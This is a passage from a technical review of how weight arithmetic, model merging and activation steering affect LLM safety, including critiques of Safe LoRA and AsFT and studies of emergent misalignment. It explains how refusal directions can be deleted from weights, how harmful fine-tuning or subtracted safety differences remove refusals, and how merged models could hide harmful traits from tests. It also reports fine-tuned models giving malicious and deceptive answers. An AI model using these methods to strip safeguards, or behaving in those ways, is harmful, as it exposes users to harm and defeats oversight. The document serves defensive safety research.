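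| Qwen | None | 68% | 20% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen | Plain difference | 63% | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| Qwen | Low-rank version | 68% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama | None | 63% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| Llama | Plain difference | 25% | 33% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama | Low-rank version | 64% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With the plain difference, Llama lost most of its accuracy and still answered two thirds of the AdvBench requests. That looks more like general damage than excessive caution. The researchers were testing their own method and may have tuned the older one less carefully, but Qwen did not collapse this way in the same comparison.

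Zhou and colleagues explain the damage by dividing the safety difference into a few directions that govern safety and a remainder that suppresses other abilities. They keep only the first part:

1. They fine-tune the safe model on 500 harmful answers and subtract the result from the safe model, which gives δ_safe.
2. They run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals as the answers, and record the outputs of each layer.
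3. For each layer, they find the output directions that account for most of the variation in those recordings. These form the columns of a matrix U.
4. They add a multiple of UUᵀδ_safe to the fine-tuned model, with extra weight on the strongest directions. Multiplying by UUᵀ discards any part of δ_safe outside the chosen directions.

The number of directions varies by layer, because some layers hold more safety information than others.

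Other successors are also designed to limit the side effects. *EnchTable* (2025) gets its safety difference by training a surrogate model on harmful data. A constraint keeps the change nearly linear during training, which should strengthen weight disentanglement. *EnchTable* then scales the difference to reduce interference with the task. SafeMERGE, a 2025 method described in the survey, merges only selected layers.

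*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) needs no harmful or safe examples at all. It averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

(1 − λ)θ_safe + λθ_tuned = θ_safe + λ(θ_tuned − θ_safe).

The right-hand side shows that this only shrinks the change made by fine-tuning. The paper reports that doing so reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task. In those models, the last part of the fine-tuning change had apparently reduced safety somewhat without helping the task.

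*HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the deployed weights unchanged, because editing them may damage what the model learned in fine-tuning. Instead, it attaches a small separate network that scores each prompt for danger. This loses the main convenience of weight arithmetic, that the repaired model runs exactly like the original.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that the arithmetic also works in reverse, so subtracting a safety difference from a safe model can produce an unsafe one. The recipes of Bhardwaj's and Zhou's groups start with making an unsafe model, so anyone who follows them to make a safety difference has already made the kind of model it is meant to prevent.

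### Many directions can move one behaviour

The success of these repairs is weak evidence that safety has a direction of its own. A small step along any direction d changes a refusal score by about g·d, where g is the gradient of the score. This change is positive for half of all directions. Most of them raise the score only slightly, but any direction with a reasonably large positive component along g raises it clearly, whatever else it changes.

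The two-weight model makes the point with three steps from (0.5, 0.5), each of which lowers reliance on the shortcut feature by the same amount:

| Step | New weights | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 |
| (0, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.0625 |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |

All three steps are equally successful when judged by w₂ alone, but they differ in training loss because the second and third also remove some of the model's ability to do the task.

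Adding the reversed weight change from a harmful training run, adding a low-rank part of that reversed change, and shrinking the weight change from fine-tuning all improved safety, though they move the weights differently. These repairs may share a component, but they can work without anyone having isolated it.

Zhou and colleagues go further and describe their safety directions as isolated from general abilities, because the model kept its accuracy at sorting questions by topic. This shows that sorting by topic did not depend much on the part they changed. But their procedure picks directions that vary most when the model handles harmful requests, and it does not exclude directions that other abilities also use. Showing that the directions are specific to safety would require comparing them with directions found in the same way for other behaviours.

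### Merging safe and unsafe models

Merging uses the same arithmetic to combine whole models. If two models A and B share a base, their weighted average is

(1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B = θ₀ + (1 − λ)δ_A + λδ_B.

Merging models works only if the points between them in weight space are also good models, which means there must be little or no barrier on the straight line connecting them. Neyshabur and colleagues found little or no barrier between fine-tuned copies of one image model. But merging can carry over unwanted traits along with useful skills, because merging methods have no way to separate the parts of a weight difference that users want from the parts they don't.

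In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular methods for merging language models and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. To address this, they treated safety as another skill for the merged model to keep. They generated examples of safe behaviour and of each model's speciality, and used both to choose how much of each model to include.

An appendix to *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests mixtures of an instruction-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights, in proportions from one tenth to nine tenths, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of base weights rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and settled near the base model's level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. This is unsurprising, because both the tuned and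 base models already had the knowledge, and the test measures what a model knows, not whether it will help someone use that knowledge.

The paper argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can download. The arithmetic does not guarantee this, because a point between two models can score worse than both, as the midpoint did in the two-layer model. A merged model might also keep enough of its instruction training to follow a harmful request competently but too little to refuse it, whereas a base model often just continues the text.

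### A smooth path with a sudden change in behaviour

The clearest recent evidence of how a trait enters a merged model concerns visible reasoning, a trait that developers want. Some model families include an instruct model, which answers quickly, and a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought first. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights within two such pairs and tested the mixtures on five sets of maths problems. One pair came from Qwen3, with 4 billion weights per model, and the other matched Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model from DeepSeek. "Visible thinking" is the share of answers with a written chain of thought.

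| Share of reasoning model | Accuracy, 4B pair | Visible thinking, 4B pair | Accuracy, 7B pair | Visible thinking, 7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 57.6% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 66.2% | 79% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |

Accuracy rises fairly steadily, and the 4B mixture with a share of 0.7 is more accurate than the reasoning model while writing about a quarter less. Visible thinking appears more abruptly in the 4B pair, where it is absent at a share of 0.3 and present in every response at 0.7.

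Yang and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the marker that opens the chain of thought and found that they moved gradually from one model to the other, without the same jump. Variation along their main direction correlated at 0.974 with the reasoning model's share of the merge. As with refusal rates, the jump probably comes from counting a yes-or-no outcome.

If a harmful trait behaved the same way, a merged model could contain much of it and still pass every test. Suppose the trait appears only when the share of its weight difference is above 0.5. Two models with shares of 0.3 would each pass, but adding both differences to one base would give a share of 0.6, and the merged model would show the trait.

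How often a merged model shows the trait also depends on the kind of question. With the 7B pair merged in equal shares, the model wrote out its thinking on 71% of the school maths problems but on none of the much harder competition problems from AIME. An evaluator who used only AIME would have concluded that the trait had not passed into the merged model.

Yang and colleagues attribute the smooth path to the similarity of the two models' weights, whose cosine is above 0.99 in every layer, and take this as a sign that the models share a basin. But the cosine is a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so almost any fine-tuned model has a high cosine with its starting point. The harmful training run of Chen and colleagues would have left the cosine practically at 1, yet it destroyed the model's refusals. The accuracy of the mixtures is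 much better evidence that no barrier lies between Yang and colleagues' two models.

The smooth path also lets developers adjust a model for each question. One version of Yang and colleagues' method uses the two original models' confidence to estimate how hard a question is, then mixes the weights accordingly. Across their experiments, this raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points and shortened answers by 29% to 40% compared with the reasoning model.

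### Changing weights or changing activations

Developers can also steer a model by leaving its weights alone and adding a vector to its activations as it runs. In some cases the two methods are exactly the same. Suppose a layer turns an input h into Wh, and r is a direction of length 1 in its output. Removing r from the output gives

Wh − r(r·Wh) = (I − rrᵀ)Wh.

We get the same result on every input by replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W. Arditi and colleagues used this in 2024 to delete the refusal direction from a model's weights, which permanently made it comply with harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead takes the refusal direction from the safe original model and writes it into the weights of the fine-tuned version.

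Other weight changes have no such exact counterpart. Changing W by ΔW shifts the layer's output by ΔW·h, which depends on the input h, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering as changing only a layer's bias, the constant added to its output, and LoRA as changing its matrix. A fixed vector can therefore imitate a weight change well only if ΔW·h is similar for all the inputs that matter.

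Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two methods inside the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In most current models it computes

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h),

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. They work out how the output responds to a small change in h and to small changes in the three matrices, and ignore terms that depend on the square of the change. The two results have the same form, with W_gΔh and W_uΔh in one where the other has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The weight change also produces one extra term, from ΔW_d. A shift applied after the MLP can supply that term, but a shift applied before it can't.

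A weight change and an activation shift can have the same form without being interchangeable. A single Δh would have to match the changes in both W_g and W_u, and usually no Δh can do that exactly. Applying the shift after the whole layer avoids this problem, since one can always subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and add the difference back. This works by definition for one input, but a simple rule that produces the right shift for every input still has to be demonstrated.

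Adila and colleagues trained such a rule, a low-rank function of the activations, at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On six tests of reasoning and maths, its average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of fine-tuning all the weights, with about 0.04% as many trainable parameters. The ICML version gives a gap of 0.4 to 1.5 points. These tests measure skill, so they don't show that the same rule could match fine-tuning on refusals or honesty.

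The two methods can also do different things. Take a layer that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The output is 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Now suppose we want 2 and −2:

- Changing the weights that scale F has no effect at x = −1, because F is zero there. The output stays at −1.
- Multiplying the whole output by a constant changes both values in the same proportion. Doubling it gives 4 and −2.
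- Doing both works. We set the weight on F to zero, which leaves x, and double the result.

Adila and colleagues found that weight changes and activation shifts trained together tend to learn the same thing. They got better results on several tests by forcing the shifts to be perpendicular to the outputs of the weight changes.

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses the relation in the other direction, to turn weight differences into steering vectors. The aim is to combine behaviours, since adding several steering vectors together often works poorly, while merging weight differences works better. The method starts with one LoRA weight difference for each behaviour and scales the k-th one by a strength s_k. The steering vector for that behaviour is the derivative of the activations with respect to s_k, taken at zero and averaged over many prompts.

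The error from treating the effect as linear is at most half the size of the second derivatives times the squared length of s. In the network with output u·v·x, this approximation predicts 3x when both strengths are 1, but the merged network gives 4x. Kunda and colleagues therefore add small correction matrices when merging the differences, and choose their strengths partly to keep the second derivatives small. Their steering vectors controlled both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing ones.

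For a small change, developers can choose between an activation shift and a weight edit on practical grounds. They can turn an activation shift up, down or off for a single request, but it works only if the software running the model applies it. A weight edit is copied along with the model and adds no computation when the model runs. For a large change, the two may behave differently even if one was derived from the other, so each needs its own tests. Neither protects a model whose weights are public, because a user can run the model without the shift or, as Arditi and colleagues did, find the refusal direction and delete it.

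## Testing whether safety has directions of its own

Adding or subtracting weight differences can make a model safer even if those differences contain much besides safety. But several defences assume that the difference between an aligned model and its base model shows which part of weight space is safe, and they restrict fine-tuning to that part. Such a defence can protect safety without harming other abilities only if safety is separable, meaning that it has directions of its own.

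### Restricting fine-tuning to the alignment difference

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute the difference V = W_aligned − W_base for each weight matrix, using pairs such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model. They then fine-tune the chat model with LoRA and project the resulting weight change ΔW:

ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The projection is meant to keep the part of ΔW that shares output directions with V and discard the rest. In each layer, the projected change replaces the original only if the cosine between the two is below a threshold. For speed, the method uses C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ instead of Ĉ, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

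The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with the faster version. Quality is a GPT-4 judge's score out of 10, except on the dialogue task, where it is word overlap with reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Quality: original, LoRA, Safe LoRA | Successful attacks: original, LoRA, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 6.31, 4.54, 6.34 | 3.0%, 95.8%, 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 34.0%, 50.7%, 49.8% | 3.0%, 45.5%, 8.8% |
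| Alpaca | 6.31, 5.06, 5.62 | 3.0%, 86.7%, 6.7% |

The dialogue result is the most impressive because the model kept nearly all of its new skill. Hsu and colleagues projected only seven layers in that experiment, about 11% of the total. Projecting more layers tended to reduce the new skill more.

The formulas don't support the explanation, though. The fine-tuned matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. If V has full rank, Ĉ reduces to VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. If V has lower rank, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Yet the exact version cut the harmfulness score of the model trained on harmful examples from 4.66 to 1.18, on a scale from 1 to 5. The geometry can't explain this drop, but rounding errors in the inverse might.

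The faster version does change the weights, but it rescales the update instead of projecting it. It multiplies the part of ΔW along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the strength of that direction. Suppose V has 100 directions, each with strength 0.1. Then ‖V‖ is 1, and the operator shrinks the update to 1% of its size even within those directions. Nearly erasing the update would explain the first row of the table, where the repaired model is almost identical to the original on both measures. It could also explain the dialogue result, since most layers there kept their full updates. A useful control would shrink the updates in the same seven layers without using V.

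*AsFT* applies a similar restriction during training. It minimises

task loss + λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²,

with Ĉ defined as above, which penalises changes perpendicular to the alignment difference. The motivation is an asymmetry. Llama-2 stayed safe for steps of up to 0.129 along the alignment difference, but only up to 0.010 along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. For Gemma-2, the limits were 0.307 and 0.005. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0006 in Llama-2, so the method treats everything perpendicular to the alignment difference as potentially harmful.

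But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the weight change from learning maths would probably be nearly perpendicular to the alignment difference too. *AsFT* compares the harmful direction with random ones, whose average cosine with the alignment difference was larger, at 0.0085. That average is puzzlingly high, because independent random directions within a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002.

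*AsFT* reports results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, 35.5% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT, which also had the highest average task score. Harmfulness stayed high when the penalty was applied to the alignment direction instead. However, that penalty is far weaker. The harmful update has a cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, so less than a millionth of its squared length lies along it. Penalizing that part barely restrains the update, whereas AsFT's penalty applies to almost all of it. A fair test would compare AsFT with an equally strong restriction unrelated to alignment.

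### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They tested two candidates for a safety subspace. One came from the difference between the official aligned model and its base. The other came from the change produced by training the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels.

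For each matrix, they took the k strongest output directions of the difference as the columns of U_k. The projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ then splits any later fine-tuning update Δ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

Δ = P_kΔ + (I − P_k)Δ.

Adding only one part back to the model shows what that part does. The controls were k singular directions drawn at random from the same difference and k directions from a random matrix.

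They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They first measured the share of each update's squared length that lay inside the subspace, ‖P_kΔ‖²/‖Δ‖². This share grew in proportion to k. It was about the same for maths and harmful updates, and about the same as for random subspaces, so neither kind of training had concentrated its changes in the strongest alignment directions.

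However, the strongest directions did affect behaviour more. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update that lay in a quarter of the directions, either the strongest quarter of the alignment difference or a quarter from a random matrix. Accuracy is measured on school maths problems after maths training, and harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5 after harmful training.

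| Model | Accuracy: before, full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness: before, full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
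| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions amplify both useful and harmful training, so their influence is general rather than specific to safety. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In Llama-3.2 1B, the strongest quarter of directions raised accuracy by 8 points and harmfulness by 0.49, compared with 4 points and 0.25 for a random quarter.

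The results for the larger models are less clear. Their maths accuracy differed by at most one point between the strongest quarter and a random one, but harmfulness rose much more with the strongest quarter. In Llama-2, it rose by 0.60 with the strongest quarter and 0.17 with the random one. The alignment directions may therefore matter more for harm than for maths in these models. But maths training raised their accuracy by only 7 to 11 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect on maths.

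A defence has to work when a single update teaches a model both useful and harmful behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on data that was 20% harmful, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the resulting update. Accuracy and harmfulness both fell. Accuracy fell faster than it did when random directions were removed, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

Training Llama-2 on the mixture raised its accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Using the alignment difference to choose which half of the directions to discard gave scores of 25% and 2.15. Discarding a random half gave the same scores.

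General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain these results. In the two Qwen models they checked, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. The pattern was also the same when they projected one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and when they trained Llama-3.2 1B for safety with direct preference optimisation, a different method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

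The results from training on safe answers alone are weaker evidence about whether a safety subspace exists, because that training hardly made the model safe. Llama-2 scored 3.54 for harmfulness afterward, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official aligned model.

### Comparing the updates with one another

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than in the strongest alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that alignment and harmful training both act on safety, in opposite ways, so their updates should share such a subspace. They compared pairs of updates by taking, from each, the fewest output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared strength. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold these two sets of directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

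overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random sets in d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The most similar pair was usually the maths and harmful updates, and was never the harmful and alignment updates in any layer of any model. For the models trained only on safe answers, the maths update was closest to the safety update.

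The maths and harmful updates both came from short fine-tuning runs with the same settings and starting model, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training. The shared setup could explain why the maths and harmful updates are so similar, but not why the maths update is closer than the harmful one to the safety update.

The measure also ignores the input side of each matrix. Suppose two updates are uaᵀ and ubᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular. Their overlap is 1 because both write to the output direction u, but the updates are perpendicular in weight space. They respond to different inputs, so one could affect only harmful requests and the other only maths problems.

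A high overlap can also hide a small difference that matters. If two sets of 100 directions have 99 in common, their overlap is at least 0.99, yet the remaining direction might be the one that controls refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of activations has the same problem. They found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those from maths prompts. That result is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in activations.

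Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces. A safe region can be curved, as in the earlier example where training followed the curve s = r²/2 with almost no loss of safety. Their experiments are strong evidence against using the largest output directions of an alignment difference as a safety filter, but they don't rule out a subspace built from inputs, gradients or directions that carry little of the weight change.

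### Sensitive directions need not be specific

The finding that safety is entangled with general learning is consistent with the evidence that tiny, well-aimed weight changes destroy refusals, because sensitivity and specificity are different properties. Safety is sensitive to a direction if a small step along it changes safety a lot, and the direction is specific to safety if that step changes little else.

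*Safety at One Shot* reports that training on a single safety example can restore a fine-tuned model's safety, and that the gradients for safety have a low-rank structure. This is evidence that safety is sensitive to changes along a few directions, but other abilities may depend on the same directions.

A model with two weights, a and b, can show both properties. The safety loss is 100a², the maths loss is (1 − a − 0.1b)², and training starts at a = b = 0. The safety loss depends only on a, but changing a is also the quickest way to reduce the maths loss. The table shows smooth gradient descent on the maths loss, both when a is frozen and when it is free to change.

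| Training | Time | a | b | Maths loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights free | 2 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 95 |
| a frozen | 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0 |
| a frozen | 200 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Freezing *a* protects safety completely. After a short run, it also seems to block nearly all of the maths learning. After a run a hundred times longer, the model has learned the maths by another route without any loss of safety. Whether a defence appears to force a trade-off can therefore depend on how long the model trains and how many other ways it has to learn the task.

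This model even has a direction that affects safety but not maths. If a rises by 1 and b falls by 10, the maths loss stays the same. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this idea in safety training. It computes gradients for several general abilities and removes from each safety update any part that lies in the subspace they span. To a first approximation, small steps then leave those abilities unchanged. But the method protects only the abilities it measures, and avoiding one shared direction can require a large move in another. In the example, changing a by 1 requires changing b by 10, which could damage a third ability that depends on b.

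*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful directions are widespread in weight space, so a defence that blocks known sensitive directions may also miss others.

### Why the defences still report gains

Randomly restricting an update can look like a safety defence, even without isolating directions specific to safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues discarded a random half of the directions from Llama-2's mixed update, the model kept half of its gain in accuracy but less than a third of its rise in harmfulness. Random restriction worked less well for Llama-3.2 1B, which kept about 38% of the gain in accuracy and 49% of the rise in harmfulness.

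How much a restriction lowers accuracy also depends on the task. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, retested both defences while developing a rival method. They fine-tuned models on harmless data and then attacked them with harmful requests, including several kinds of prompt designed to bypass refusals. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then task accuracy.

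| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | *AsFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 25.9%, 36.2% | 8.3%, 31.1% | 5.3%, 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, school maths | 47.5%, 57.2% | 10.3%, 48.4% | 4.1%, 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harder maths | 5.8%, 25.3% | 3.9%, 22.0% | 3.4%, 5.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 7.5%, 92.8% | 5.7%, 83.2% | 4.1%, 91.5% |

*AsFT* made the models safer but greatly reduced their maths accuracy. The 19.7% accuracy on school maths is about what Ponkshe and colleagues measured for Llama-2 before any maths training, although the two groups may have prompted the model differently. On news topics, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The original *AsFT* experiments showed no such loss on school maths, but they used less data and a lower learning rate. Kim and colleagues may also have tuned the rival methods less carefully than their own.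 Still, the retest results fit the idea that these defences work partly by limiting how much the model learns.

### Looking for better coordinates

Kim and colleagues cite Ponkshe's study and accept that safety and other abilities are entangled in the original weights. They argue that a different set of coordinates can separate them better. For each layer, they record the inputs it receives when the model refuses harmful requests, and find the main directions of those inputs. With these directions as the columns of U, they rewrite the weight matrix as

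W̃ = WU.

This rotation doesn't change what the network computes. Each number in W̃ now describes the response to one of those input directions, rather than to one input coordinate as in W. Kim and colleagues freeze the 10% of rotated weights that most affect the loss on refusals, then fine-tune the rest.

To measure how specific this protection is, they used new safety and maths examples and calculated how much of the inputs' squared length lay along protected directions.

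| Coordinates | Safety examples | Maths examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1% | 28.7% | 1.12 |
| Rotated | 53.0% | 35.9% | 1.48 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no preference for safety. The rotation makes the protection more specific, but it still covers more than a third of the maths inputs by this measure. Kim and colleagues say that this doesn't imply complete separation.

The rotation had a modest effect on behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time and accuracy was 41.2%. Freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the original coordinates lowered attack success to 9.2% and accuracy to 40.4%, so most of the improvement didn't need the rotation. With the rotation, attack success was 6.9% and accuracy was 39.0%. Rearranging or randomly rotating the output side as well, which adds no information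 about safety, raised attack success to between 8.2% and 8.4%, so differences of one or two points may be accidental. A random rotation of the input side would be a better control for the method's main claim.

Other defences also look for safety in a layer's inputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each update on the input side so that it doesn't change the layer's outputs on a set of harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses activation statistics to divide the weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant parts, and reports low harmfulness and good task performance even when 20% of the training data is harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues' output projections don't test these subspaces. A direct test would fine-tune on useful and harmful data separately, then project both updates in the same way. It would check whether the projection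 blocks harmful learning more than one using a random input subspace of the same size, while leaving useful learning intact.

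## Emergent misalignment as a test

The defences in the last section mostly look for safety directions by studying refusals. Emergent misalignment offers a different test, because training on a narrow set of harmful examples changes a model's behaviour on subjects not covered by the examples. Narrow training would have this effect if it pushed the weights along a direction specific to misalignment. It could also have this effect if misaligned models occupied a separate region of weight space, or if training made the model use something it already contained.

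### The finding and its control

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. As a control, they trained on nearly the same code but had the user ask for it as teaching material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment.

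A judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least about 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on 8 selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

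More than one solution fits the insecure-code data, as in the two-weight model. Let w₁ be a change that affects only coding and w₂ a general shift towards harmful behaviour, and suppose that either can produce insecure code. The training loss is again (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so the narrow solution (1, 0) and the broad solution (0, 1) fit the data equally well. We can distinguish them only by asking the model about other subjects. Emergent misalignment is therefore closer to a true shortcut than the loss of refusals is.

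### A shared direction in the activations

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They subtracted the models' average activations on aligned answers from their average activations on misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

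The direction also reduced misalignment in a different fine-tune. It was extracted from a medical model with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. Removing it from the activations of a model with 336 larger adapters, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

A single rank-1 adapter provides a direction in the weights to compare with this one. The adapter changes a matrix by baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for an input h it adds (a·h)b to the layer's output. In effect, b is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. One adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but its b was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction at the same layer, with a cosine of only 0.04. Two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

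Removing the small overlap from b lowered misalignment by 30%, even though it took away only 0.16% of b's squared length. Removing the direction from the activations at that layer lowered misalignment by 76%. The changes caused by the two vectors also became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42. Different weight changes can therefore produce similar activations in later layers, and comparing only the weights could miss this similarity.

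The nine-adapter model's adapters had partly specialised. Turning up six of them made 52% of answers misaligned, and none of those misaligned answers were about medicine. Turning up two others, which seemed specific to medicine, made 75% of answers misaligned, but only 7.7% of answers were medically misaligned. These two adapters evidently carried a lot of general misalignment too.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that separate fine-tunes also rely on some of the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of harmful advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after they replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the original model.

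| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, but the test used only nine questions. Replacing a head's output also undoes any changes that reached the head from earlier layers, so the result doesn't show which weight changes were responsible.

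### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

These directions come from models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created them. Nadaf looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then processed that answer twice more, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

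Nadaf took the four strongest directions of these differences in each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports). The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score 0.00078. Beating the random score is weak evidence, because subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped even more, by 0.801. A better check is to compare the persona directions that the domains share with the style directions they share. These overlapped by only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly something other than style.

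Nadaf then intervened on the subspace in three ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |

Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions from the activations left misalignment at 27.5%, and adding a random vector of the same length caused none. This is good evidence that the persona subspace matters and can produce misalignment without any change to the weights. But a random subspace probably carries less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal amount of activity.

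The first intervention also eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A score for bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the same persona, or the intervention may have stopped the model from portraying any bad character. Nadaf could not distinguish these explanations. The score also uses the same alignment ratings as the test for broad misalignment, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will lower it.

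The timing of the removal also made a large difference. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to be needed for misalignment to form in this model, but once misaligned, the model may also express misalignment in other ways.

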